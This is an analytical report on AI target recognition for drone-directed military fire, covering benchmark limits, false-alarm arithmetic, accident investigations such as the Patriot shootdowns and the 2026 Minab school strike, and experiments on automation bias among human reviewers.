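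The US Army tested target recognition software in an exercise in November 2025. According to Breaking Defense's *‘That’s a tank’* (2025), the 4th Infantry Division spent a week training the software on the old vehicles used as targets on the range. The software then searched live drone video for T-72 tanks, according to ASDNews' *How NGC2 Is Expanding the Battlefield Network at Ivy Sting 2* (2025). The division's commander said a recognised tank "generates the fire mission", with a person reviewing the software's conclusion. The software was good at identifying one target but could not yet tell several apart, an ability that a later Breaking Defense article said the Army hoped for.

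Neither account gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The software had also been trained on the same wrecks it was supposed to find, so the exercise most resembled the easiest condition in the infrared test.

Tests on radar images produce much higher scores. *SAR-RAG* (2026) reports 99.24 per cent accuracy in classifying vehicles in images from synthetic-aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes as the aircraft moves. That is far better than the 21 per cent or so expected from guessing based on the known mix of vehicles. But the score measures only how well the software names a vehicle, which is easier when someone has already found it. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) observes that most radar collections put the target in the centre of the image or show nothing else, and that earlier vehicle collections came from ideal environments. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*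 warns that recent software scores so highly on the classic collections that they can hardly show further progress.

### Weather, camouflage and unfamiliar vehicles

Fog, rain, snow and darkness can make ordinary and infrared cameras much less effective, according to CSIS. *Benchmarking UAV-based Vehicle Re-Identification under Simulated Weather Conditions* (2026) found that adding artificial fog and rain to drone images made it substantially harder to match a vehicle with earlier pictures of it. A drone would have to do this if a truck it was following drove under trees and a similar truck came out. Simulated fog only approximates real fog, but real examples are scarce. *A Review of Vision-Based Vehicle Detection for UAV-Based Traffic Monitoring* (2026) lists the lack of large, well-labelled datasets as a key limitation and recommends more variety in weather, roads and vehicle types.

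Changes of scenery can matter just as much. Project Maven, an American military programme begun in 2017, uses software to find objects in drone video and other imagery. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than against dusty ground. The software also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on tanks that had lost their turrets. The review does not define "success rate", so the size of the drop is more informative than either number.

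Camouflage greatly lowered a recogniser's score in Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. The recogniser had learned 15 types of military vehicle from uncamouflaged photographs. It scored 86.6 on the strict measure for uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 for camouflaged ones. Adding artificially camouflaged pictures to the training images raised the second score to 69.9. The test images were mostly close-up photographs taken from the ground, with the vehicles still clearly visible, so the software mainly had trouble naming them. A drone would also have trouble finding them.

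An army will also meet equipment that was missing from its software's training images. *Generalization Limits in Vehicle Re-Identification* (2026) tested this problem with civilian traffic cameras. Networks trained to match saloon cars, vans and similar vehicles performed poorly on trucks, buses and other types that were not in their training data. An expert quoted by UNN says that current software can pick out the object that most closely matches a stored image and head towards it. If the enemy's trucks have left the area, the closest match may be a farmer's truck.

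The evidence on decoys is mostly opinion. CSIS claims in its summary that recognition software counters decoys and camouflage, but later says that both confuse algorithms as well as human operators. It gives no test scores to settle the matter. Both statements may be true at different times, because Ukrainian engineers keep retraining their software as the enemy's methods change, and new decoys could fool software that recognises older ones.

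The same paper reports that recognition ranges in Ukraine have grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in ideal conditions. Like the paper's other figures, these come from interviews with officials and manufacturers, with no published test to support them. One Ukrainian company, ZIR System, also says its software locks on to targets at 1 kilometre. The improvement is plausible, but the ranges are hard to interpret without knowing how often the software misses a tank or mistakes something else, such as a tractor, for a target.

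### How good software produces mostly wrong targets

Suppose a drone surveys a district containing 20 real targets and 980 other objects that software might mistake for targets, such as cars, farm machines and sheds. A recogniser with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent would flag 18 of the real targets and about 20 of the other objects. Slightly more than half of the 38 flagged objects would therefore not be targets, even though the software had classified about 98 per cent of the 1,000 objects correctly.

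The share of wrong nominations depends heavily on how common real targets are:

| Real targets among 1,000 objects | Correct nominations | Wrong nominations | Share of nominations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 16 | 8% |
| 20 | 18 | About 20 | 52% |
| 2 | About 2 | About 20 | 92% |

The software is the same in all three rows. A firing range resembles the first row, or is even easier, because most vehicles there are targets. Farmland behind the front may resemble the last row. An army that measured 8 per cent on the range could reasonably believe its software was ready, then find over such farmland that nine in ten nominations were wrong.

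Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of Manson's book, reports that Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time. American special operators in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it. That error rate doesn't necessarily mean the software was very poor, because the recogniser in the example has the same problem with a false-alarm rate of only 2 per cent. Maven's early software was also useful at times, as in one raid when it detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

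Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed targets. If it cut the false-alarm rate to 0.2 per cent and the detection rate to 70 per cent, the software would nominate 14 of the 20 real targets and about two wrong ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the six missed targets can do and who is in the two wrongly nominated ones, so setting the threshold, like setting a target's value, is a command decision.

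If the drone surveys the same district ten times and its errors are independent, each harmless object has about an 18 per cent chance of being flagged at least once (1 − 0.98¹⁰), so nearly 180 would be wrongly nominated. In practice the software would often repeat the same mistakes, so the total would be lower, but it would still grow with each flight.

If fire requires human approval, somebody has to reject those nominations, and a later section covers how reliably people do this. Without human approval, every nomination that passed the remaining automatic checks would become a fire mission.

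### How many tests a reliability claim needs

A manufacturer whose software has never attacked the wrong kind of object in testing can claim only an upper limit on its error rate. By the calculation used earlier for the Yuma trials, this limit is roughly 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence after a large number *n* of independent trials without an error. For 300 such trials, the limit is about 1 per cent.

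| Claimed limit on the error rate | Trials needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 |

A single error raises the first number from about 300 to about 470.

Consecutive video frames show almost the same scene, so they are not independent trials. Eker and colleagues kept only every tenth frame from one of their collections for this reason. The French drone footage in Liezenga and colleagues' test has 654 frames from 13 videos. If each video counts as one trial, the true error rate could be as high as 21 per cent even if the system made no errors in the test. The number of independent trials is probably between 13 and 654, but the frame count alone does not determine it.

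The limit also applies only to the conditions in the test. Testing on 300 clear summer days and 300 pictures of tanks does not show how well the software works in snow or how often it flags a school bus. Retraining also restarts the count, as the nightly code changes did at Yuma. A developer can reduce this problem by running every new version on a large library of recorded video, provided nobody also uses the library for training.

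### Would a tired person do better?

Human observers also make mistakes, and presumably do worse when they are afraid or short of sleep. AI's supporters hope that algorithms will make decisions precise enough to limit civilian and friendly-fire casualties (Breaking Defense, 2026). Kraus reports that an important member of the Maven team, who had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would never have taken the shot and that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

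The first claim may be true of that attack, but the second is false as a general statement. Tech Brew reports that in US military tests as of 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts about 84 per cent. These figures are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026, because they are second-hand and this software can change a lot in two years. They do show that software could be worse than people after seven years of development. Tech Brew doesn't mention whether the analysts were rested, which matters for the argument about tired people.

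A Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people say AI will save lives without specifying how. Software could help with some tasks, because it can watch an empty road for nine hours without a lapse in attention and search every part of every frame for people near a target. It is much less clear how it would help when a truck is labelled correctly but its driver is a civilian. CSIS asserts that recognition software detects and classifies targets more accurately than human operators, but offers no side-by-side results.

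In a fair comparison, people and software would analyze the same recorded video, with realistic numbers of civilian vehicles and from places and seasons not in the software's training data. Some of the people should be rested and others near the end of a night shift. They should have the time and information they would have in service, such as radio reports, because removing these would handicap people more than software. The researchers would need to know what each object was, and they should count missed targets and false alarms separately. It would also be worth testing people using the software, since they may do better or worse than people or software alone.

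Such a test would have to be large to compare rates of rare mistakes. About 50 separate decisions from each side would be enough to distinguish reliably between success rates of 60 and 84 per cent, but distinguishing an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.5 per cent would take about 4,700 from each. (Both sample sizes assume an 80 per cent chance of finding the difference if it exists, and a 5 per cent chance of a false positive.) Nobody can test people under fire on that scale, so any comparison will have to rely on exercises, tired volunteers and records of real missions.

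Even if the software clearly performed better in tests, using it would not necessarily reduce deaths. Kraus notes that more efficient targeting could lead commanders to order more strikes, including in places where civilians are at risk.

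## Investigations of accidents and mistaken strikes

Accident investigations can show how an error gets past everyone and kills people, because investigators work backwards from the deaths through each step. Recognition tests count errors but don't trace them in this way. The four cases below involve a howitzer with a crew, an air-defence missile, an anti-aircraft gun and a cruise missile. Artillery did not choose its own target in any of them, so they are only indirect evidence about automated, drone-directed artillery. In each case, though, people relied on a machine or a record that they could not quickly check.

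### Fort Drum, 2002

At 7:20 a.m. on 20 March 2002, two artillery shells exploded near a mess tent at Fort Drum, an army post in New York, where soldiers of a military intelligence battalion were eating breakfast. The Associated Press (2002) reported one soldier dead and 14 injured, about 200 yards from the edge of a 90-square-mile target area. A second soldier, a linguist, died that night. The shells had landed about a mile and a half short of their target, according to AccessWDUN's *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent* (2002).

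According to a widely repeated account, the fire-direction software was to blame. A soldier reportedly left the target's altitude blank, and the program treated the blank as zero and computed the aim for a target at sea level. News reports from the days after the accident give no cause, and without the Army's own finding, the account remains unconfirmed.

Simple geometry helps to test this account. A shell aimed at a point below the real ground lands short by roughly the altitude error divided by the tangent of its angle of descent. Fort Drum lies about 200 metres above sea level, so a missing altitude would make a shell descending at 20 degrees fall about 550 metres short. That error is in the right direction but is less than a quarter of a mile and a half. To account for the whole shortfall, the shell would have had to descend at about 5 degrees, which is very flat for a howitzer. Either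 there was a second error or the account became less accurate in the retelling.

If the account is broadly correct, the error occurred when the aim was computed, and nobody caught it when checking where the shells would land. Zero is a valid altitude for a target on a beach, so nothing would have looked wrong at later steps. A program that required someone to enter an altitude before computing the aim would have prevented the error.

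Where a stray shell lands does not show why it missed. In 1989, a round from a distant training area killed three trainees and a drill sergeant at Fort Sill, Oklahoma. *Reunion gives some Soldiers closure* (Crawley, 2009) describes the round as overcharged, meaning it was fired with too much propellant. Correct firing data would not have prevented the accident.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

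Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at threats. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing three airmen. Fox News reported that in another incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which then bombed a radar.

The batteries were there to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air-defence role, but they could defend themselves against missiles that home in on radars. The system classified one of the two aircraft as a radar-homing missile and the other as a ballistic missile, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel. Crews saw the computers' output as icons on a screen, MIT Technology Review reports. The crew that fired at the Tornado had 60 seconds to decide what the approaching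 dot was, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004).

There are two official explanations. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, blamed a fault in the Tornado's transponder, the device that answers a coded radio challenge to show that an aircraft is friendly. It concluded that the battery's crew had fired "in perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The Defense Science Board examined the whole system and found more faults. The coded challenge had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Links to other air-defence systems were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". The operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software.

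SpaceNews summarised this as too much autonomy, which is fair because the board recommended more operator control, but the summary leaves out why the protocol was automatic. Designers had prepared Patriot for heavy missile attacks, when a pause to think could mean losing a city or an airfield. In 2003 the batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none of those missiles caused damage. A slower protocol might have saved the three airmen, but it might also have let a missile through.

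In Iraq, Patriot encountered nine missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. It shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 flights, but these made up 18 per cent of the eleven objects that the board describes it firing at. As with the recogniser searching farmland, a low error rate still made a large share of the detections wrong because real targets were rare, though the Patriot figures come from a war.

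The dispute is over how much the transponder explains. Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* argues that simple transponder faults seem unlikely, given three separate incidents. It quotes Theodore Postol, a physicist and longstanding critic of Patriot, who suspected that the fault lay in how the system interpreted the replies. He said there was never a reason to fire at an aeroplane, since the Iraqi air force was grounded. A rule against firing at aircraft would have been a good one, but it would not have helped a crew whose screen showed a missile, because the software had to identify the object as an aircraft before the rule could apply.

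Identification therefore failed first, and then the check for friendly forces. Little more detail is public. The board's full report is secret, and according to its summary, investigators often had too little data to establish the exact causes.

### The gun at Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at a South African army training centre at Lohatla. It was one of eight guns in a line, 20 metres apart, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). Technicians had just finished repairing it, and the soldiers were using live ammunition for the first time in the exercise. Defence minister Mosiuoa Lekota said in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* that another battery had done the same exercise successfully two days before.

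An early press account, IOL's *9 killed in army horror*, described an officer who tried to stop the swinging gun while it fired hundreds of shells and emptied two 250-round magazines. Lekota, the minister, gave the magazine's capacity as 137 rounds and told parliament that the burst had lasted an eighth of a second. Guns of this type fire roughly 1,100 rounds a minute from both barrels, so they would fire two or three shells in that time. That seems few for 24 casualties, even with explosive shells and people standing close together, but hundreds of shells would not fit Lekota's account at all.

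Whether a person could have stopped the gun depends on how long it fired. If it fired for many seconds, an emergency switch within the officer's reach might have saved lives. If it fired for only an eighth of a second, no one could have reacted in time, and only a built-in safeguard, such as a block on firing outside a safe arc, could have worked.

A board of inquiry under a retired general reported in January 2008. According to Semono, it found that on gun 124 the connection broke between the gearbox that turns the gun sideways and a lever for selecting hand or motor drive. ITWeb reported that a police investigation also found a mechanical error and ruled out both negligence and a software fault.

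There was some reason to suspect the software. A man named Young, who had attended earlier firing trials, told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times. The testers had put up two steel poles with a rope between them to limit its swing, and it knocked the poles down. He had also heard that Oerlikon warned against fully automatic control of this model. South Africa automated the guns anyway, without the maker's help, because it was under an arms embargo.

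The mechanical explanation is much better supported than the software one. Young's account is a good reason to examine the software, but it concerns other guns, years earlier. Jim O'Halloran of Jane's, the defence publisher, expected a "simple mechanical failure" from the start, according to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007). He was right about the type of failure, though he guessed at a jammed shell and the board blamed the gearbox connection. A technical committee that included independent engineers did the detailed work, and Kirsten (2008) described its process in a conference poster, *Accident investigation*.

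The failure occurred during firing, since nobody had selected the wrong target. The accident shows that a machine can fire in a direction that neither a person nor a program had set. Better target recognition would not prevent this kind of failure.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers dead, while Amnesty International counted 156 dead in total. The article, by Bloomberg, is the fullest account of the Pentagon's internal investigation and relies on anonymous officials who took part in it.

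The school stood on land that had been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence and a separate entrance had appeared, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, and a 2018 image shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note about them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a military facility.

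The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, the Times also found that officials had relied on satellite pictures about seven years old that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image, because a picture taken in 2019 should have shown the pitch. The pictures may have been older, or people may have looked at them without recognising a school.

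Accounts differ on whether anybody had a warning. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff expected the Maven Smart System to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Maven, which began as the image-recognition programme whose tests are described earlier, is now a much larger planning system made by Palantir. CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did mark records that needed rechecking, but commanders set the warnings aside to move faster (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Analysts had updated mobile and more dangerous targets first, leaving fixed sites like this one until last. Both accounts could be true if the alerts reached the commanders but not the staff, or appeared in a different program from the one the staff were using.

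Maven's role in the strike is known in outline. Staff entered the site into it under the wrong classification, along with many other potential targets, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Work on target lists took several minutes, compared with hours in earlier wars. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon used Maven to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* adds that Maven takes in data from language models such as Anthropic's Claude. None of these accounts traces the school's false label, which was years old and came from a database, to a language model or to image recognition.

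Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans made the final decision on what to attack, and nothing published contradicts him. But as Semafor points out, reviewers who saw only the old material had little reason to doubt it. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Its review was routine but not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the mistake.

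No official finding on the Iran school strike has been published. Preliminary work established by early March that the United States was probably responsible, but the government has not publicly accepted this. Investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was due to a need to look further into failures going back years, according to Egypt Independent. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended to hold the report until after the elections, although it had been nearly complete for months. United Nations investigators concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

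The target was misidentified years before the war, and the review that should have caught the error also failed. The evidence supports the criticisms that AI helped people process targets faster than they could check them, and that some of them trusted it to do a check that it apparently did not do. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) is right that the reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack a school. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Its denial about the data is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the software encouraged people to trust old records.

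It is uncertain whether the school would have survived without Maven. A slower staff using the same database would have found the same label. They might have had more time to request a new picture, or they might have been just as rushed and skipped that too.

One important difference with a drone-directed gun is that the drone's camera would show the place as it is now. A camera over Minab that Saturday morning might have shown children in a schoolyard. This would have helped only if somebody had been watching, or if the software had been checking for signs of a school as well as a target.

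### The approval button in Washington

Minab has become the main example in the American debate on AI targeting. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a group of members of Congress, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the recommendation.

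This was testimony rather than a measurement, and the laboratory experiments in the next section test the claim more directly. The cases support part of it. The Patriot crew lacked time and information, and at Minab the reviewers lacked a recent picture. But in CNN's account, the commanders had been told that the records were old and had the power to wait, and they went ahead. If that account is correct, a better-designed approval step would not have helped much.

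Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Palantir has added a function to Maven that searches the intelligence behind a target for anything that would rule it out, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. Some experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps, The Decoder reports. These checks are sensible, but they produce more warnings, and they only work if someone is willing to delay an attack because of a warning.

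### Warnings that went nowhere

In three of the four cases, somebody knew about the weakness before anyone died. Training exercises had shown that Patriot's coded challenge worked badly, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it. A pin had failed on a similar Oerlikon gun in another country, but the South Africans had not received a report of it. The analyst's note about Minab sat in the wrong system for almost seven years. Adding another person at the end of the chain would not have given this knowledge to the people who needed it.

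The safeguards existed and would have passed an inspection, but they were inadequate. The Patriot missile system had a way to recognise friendly aircraft, and Central Command still had a civilian-harm team, but only one person was on it. An army could make the same mistake with unmanned launchers if it required an officer to approve every target but gave that officer forty launchers to watch.

Old data can cause much the same error as the blank altitude field at Fort Drum. If a database has no rule for age, a site that was military in 2013 stays listed as military until someone changes the entry, just as a program may treat an empty altitude field as sea level. In both cases the program shows a definite answer where "unknown" would be more accurate. An artillery system could mark a record as unknown after a fixed time and block the target's nomination until someone checked it again. Commanders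 would sometimes lose a real target this way, and they would be tempted to lengthen the time limit at the start of a war, when they have the most targets and the least time to check them.

### What accident reports leave out

Investigators start from an accident, so their reports rarely show how often a failure occurs. The Patriot inquiry is a partial exception because the board counted the flights. The error rate for Minab can't be calculated from one school and the more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, because nobody has published how many of the other targets were also wrong. A missile that destroys an empty warehouse by mistake may never lead to an inquiry.

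The choice of cases is skewed too. Armies investigate strikes that kill their own soldiers, and newspapers investigate those that kill more than a hundred children, but a shell that lands harmlessly in a field because of an altitude error is less likely to be investigated. Lessons can also spread before anyone knows the cause. An Army briefing in 2003 circulated lessons from the Patriot incidents without explicitly stating their causes, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

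Hindsight makes the missed clues look more obvious than they were. The school is easy to recognise in the satellite picture for anyone who already knows it is there, but an analyst with several hundred sites to review that week was looking at a small coloured rectangle beside a base.

The most serious gap in these investigations is that they miss the mistakes people prevent. When a staff officer rejects a target because the trucks look like a farmer's, no attack takes place, so there is nothing to investigate. Suppose two brigades each attack one wrong target in a year. In the first, software nominated ten wrong targets and the staff rejected nine. In the second, it nominated one and the staff approved it. The two accident reports could be identical, but without staff review the first brigade would have made ten mistaken attacks and the second would still have made one.

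An army could tell these brigades apart only if it recorded every rejected nomination and cancelled mission, with the reason, and later checked whether the decision was right. Fire-control software could log most of this automatically. The four cases show that people at the end of the chain can fail to stop an error, but without such records they don't show how many errors those people usually stop.

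## Experiments on people who supervise targeting software

Experiments can measure how often reviewers stop a mistake, because the researcher decides when the software's advice is wrong and counts how often people follow it. Automation bias typically leads people to follow a machine's bad advice. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine, and it can also kill people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

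A person who must approve each target improves targeting only if they reject wrong targets at a higher rate than right ones. Someone who rejected a tenth of proposed targets at random would prevent a tenth of the mistaken attacks, but an army could achieve the same by firing a tenth less often.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question. About 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten real ones, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their first answer. The researchers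 randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the instructions called it extensively tested or still in training, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI but not its limits.

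The curve is better evidence of who listens to AI than of who trusts it too much, because these percentages count people who corrected a mistake on good advice together with people who abandoned a right answer on bad advice. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser.

### Cadets at West Point

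In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and this time counted the errors. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the easier rounds for this comparison, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. These percentages seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. For rounds with wrong advice only, the estimated rates are 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the civilians, after statistical adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

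Even the higher figures leave out some wrong approvals. A participant who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no answer to change, so did not count as biased, but a reviewer who made that mistake would still approve the wrong target. Cadets got 77 per cent of the untimed practice rounds right, so their own mistakes may have matched the bad advice more often than the advice changed their minds.

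Participants apparently rejected sound advice much more often, in 44.4 per cent of trials for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. This result is doubtful because the number of trials is about what one would expect if it included the rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. Keeping an answer that the AI had just confirmed would then count as rejecting its advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from other reasons for keeping an answer.

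The cadets' lower rate of following bad advice is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. West Point teaches them about AI and decisions in war, but it also selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited to the study took part. The civilians answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot and seen it make things up. Kahn and colleagues think training probably helped but say they can't prove it.

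### A robot that guessed

People deferred far more in a simulated drone strike described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight grey aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants did not know its responses were random, though it said that it could be wrong. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, having been warned in the instructions that mistakes could kill children.

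| Participants | Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | Accuracy before its advice | Accuracy after it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 students, in a laboratory | 58.3% | 72.1% | 53.8% |
| 423 volunteers, online | 67.3% | 65.0% | 41.3% |

The online volunteers did worse than chance in the end. Their rates are not directly comparable with the cadets' 8.3 per cent because they count only disagreements, but that difference in counting is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The cadets could look for the wing shape in the picture, whereas the drone participants had only a faint memory to rely on because the picture on the screen no longer showed the answer. Deferring to a robot that might have seen better was reasonable, though it led to poor results here. Those who deferred had also been less confident at the start.

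*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* describes another experiment, in which participants had to pick out a terrorist from a group of people. Almost nobody chose person C until the researchers told half the participants that an AI had chosen C. Then 35 per cent of that half chose C too, and some said they did so because artificial intelligence makes no mistakes.

An officer looking at a blurred vehicle labeled "military truck" is probably in a situation more like that of the drone participants than that of the cadets. The cadets are a better comparison if the officer can move the camera, zoom in or ask a patrol.

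### One reviewer and a queue

Time limits how much checking a reviewer can do. Suppose one reviewer needs 30 seconds per nomination on average and can therefore handle at most 120 an hour. If nominations arrive at random and review times also vary randomly, a standard queue formula gives the average time from nomination to decision:

average time in hours = 1 ÷ (120 − nominations per hour)

Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* similarly treats an operator's work as a flow of tasks through a system.

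| Nominations per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time waiting and under review |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | 1 minute |
| 90 | 75% | 2 minutes |
| 110 | 92% | 6 minutes |
| 115 | 96% | 12 minutes |
| 120 or more | 100% | Keeps growing |

The delay triples between 90 and 110 nominations an hour because the reviewer has little spare time to clear the backlog after a burst. If a target is worth attacking only within five minutes of its nomination, about 8 per cent of nominations expire before a decision at 90 an hour, and 43 per cent at 110. If an army had cut the rest of the chain to twenty seconds, review would account for nearly all the remaining delay.

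The easiest way to remove that delay is to review each nomination less carefully. If the reviewer spends 20 seconds on each one instead of 30, the average time at 110 nominations an hour falls from six minutes to 51 seconds. Approving ten nominations together after a one-minute look leaves six seconds for each. The commander sees the shorter delay immediately, but the additional mistakes may not be discovered for weeks, if ever. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* warns of the same danger for a pilot who has to choose from a fast-moving list of targets that includes a mislabeled civilian aircraft.

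Staff cuts add to the load. Kahn and colleagues report that twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than two thousand people from the 2003 Iraq war. At the same output, each person is responsible for about a hundred times as many targets.

### One person and many machines

A simple estimate of how many drones one operator can supervise depends on how long each drone can run unattended and how long it needs the operator's attention. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) also included the time that drones spend waiting. This reduced the predicted number of drones by up to 67 per cent, mainly because of delays from lost awareness of the situation, such as when an operator doesn't notice for some time that a drone needs help.

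Waiting still reduced capacity by 36 per cent when operators dealt only with exceptions. Delay is also relevant to human-supervised fire because a launcher may fire before its supervisor notices a problem, whereas a drone that waits too long for help only loses time.

In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel redirected missiles in flight while doing other tasks. Their performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles, the largest number tested. The results suggested that performance drops once an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. If that figure also applies to reviewing targets, the reviewer with 90 nominations an hour is already above it, even though the two-minute delay looks acceptable.

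*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports a much larger number, concluding that one person can supervise 100 robots. In November 2021, at an army training site built to resemble a town, two trained commanders took turns directing ground robots and small drones through a virtual-reality headset. Software estimated their workload from physical and other measurements, and 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 estimates indicated overload.

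Coded tags on walls and boxes stood for hostile fighters and non-combatants, and the robots looked up each code in a table, so the commanders didn't have to decide who was an enemy. The exercise is good evidence that one trained person can direct a hundred robots around a town, but it didn't test whether that person could review a hundred robots' targets. The same distinction applies to the Army's plan for one DeepFires command vehicle to control up to four launchers. Moving four launchers around may be easy, but reviewing targets for even one would be too much work if it received 120 nominations an hour.

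### Is approval a formality?

This evidence can be read to mean that approval becomes a formality when operators must decide quickly. Support for this reading comes from the participants who obeyed a robot that was guessing, the arithmetic of the queue, and the Patriot crews in Iraq, whom the Army had trained to trust the software. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes a statement in which American diplomats conceded that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment, if any.

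The best-known example from a real war is disputed. Early reports said that Israeli officers in Gaza had only seconds to approve targets from a program called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably wrong and attribute the results to the confidence level that commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, giving each reviewer more time would have changed little, because commanders had already made the permissive decision.

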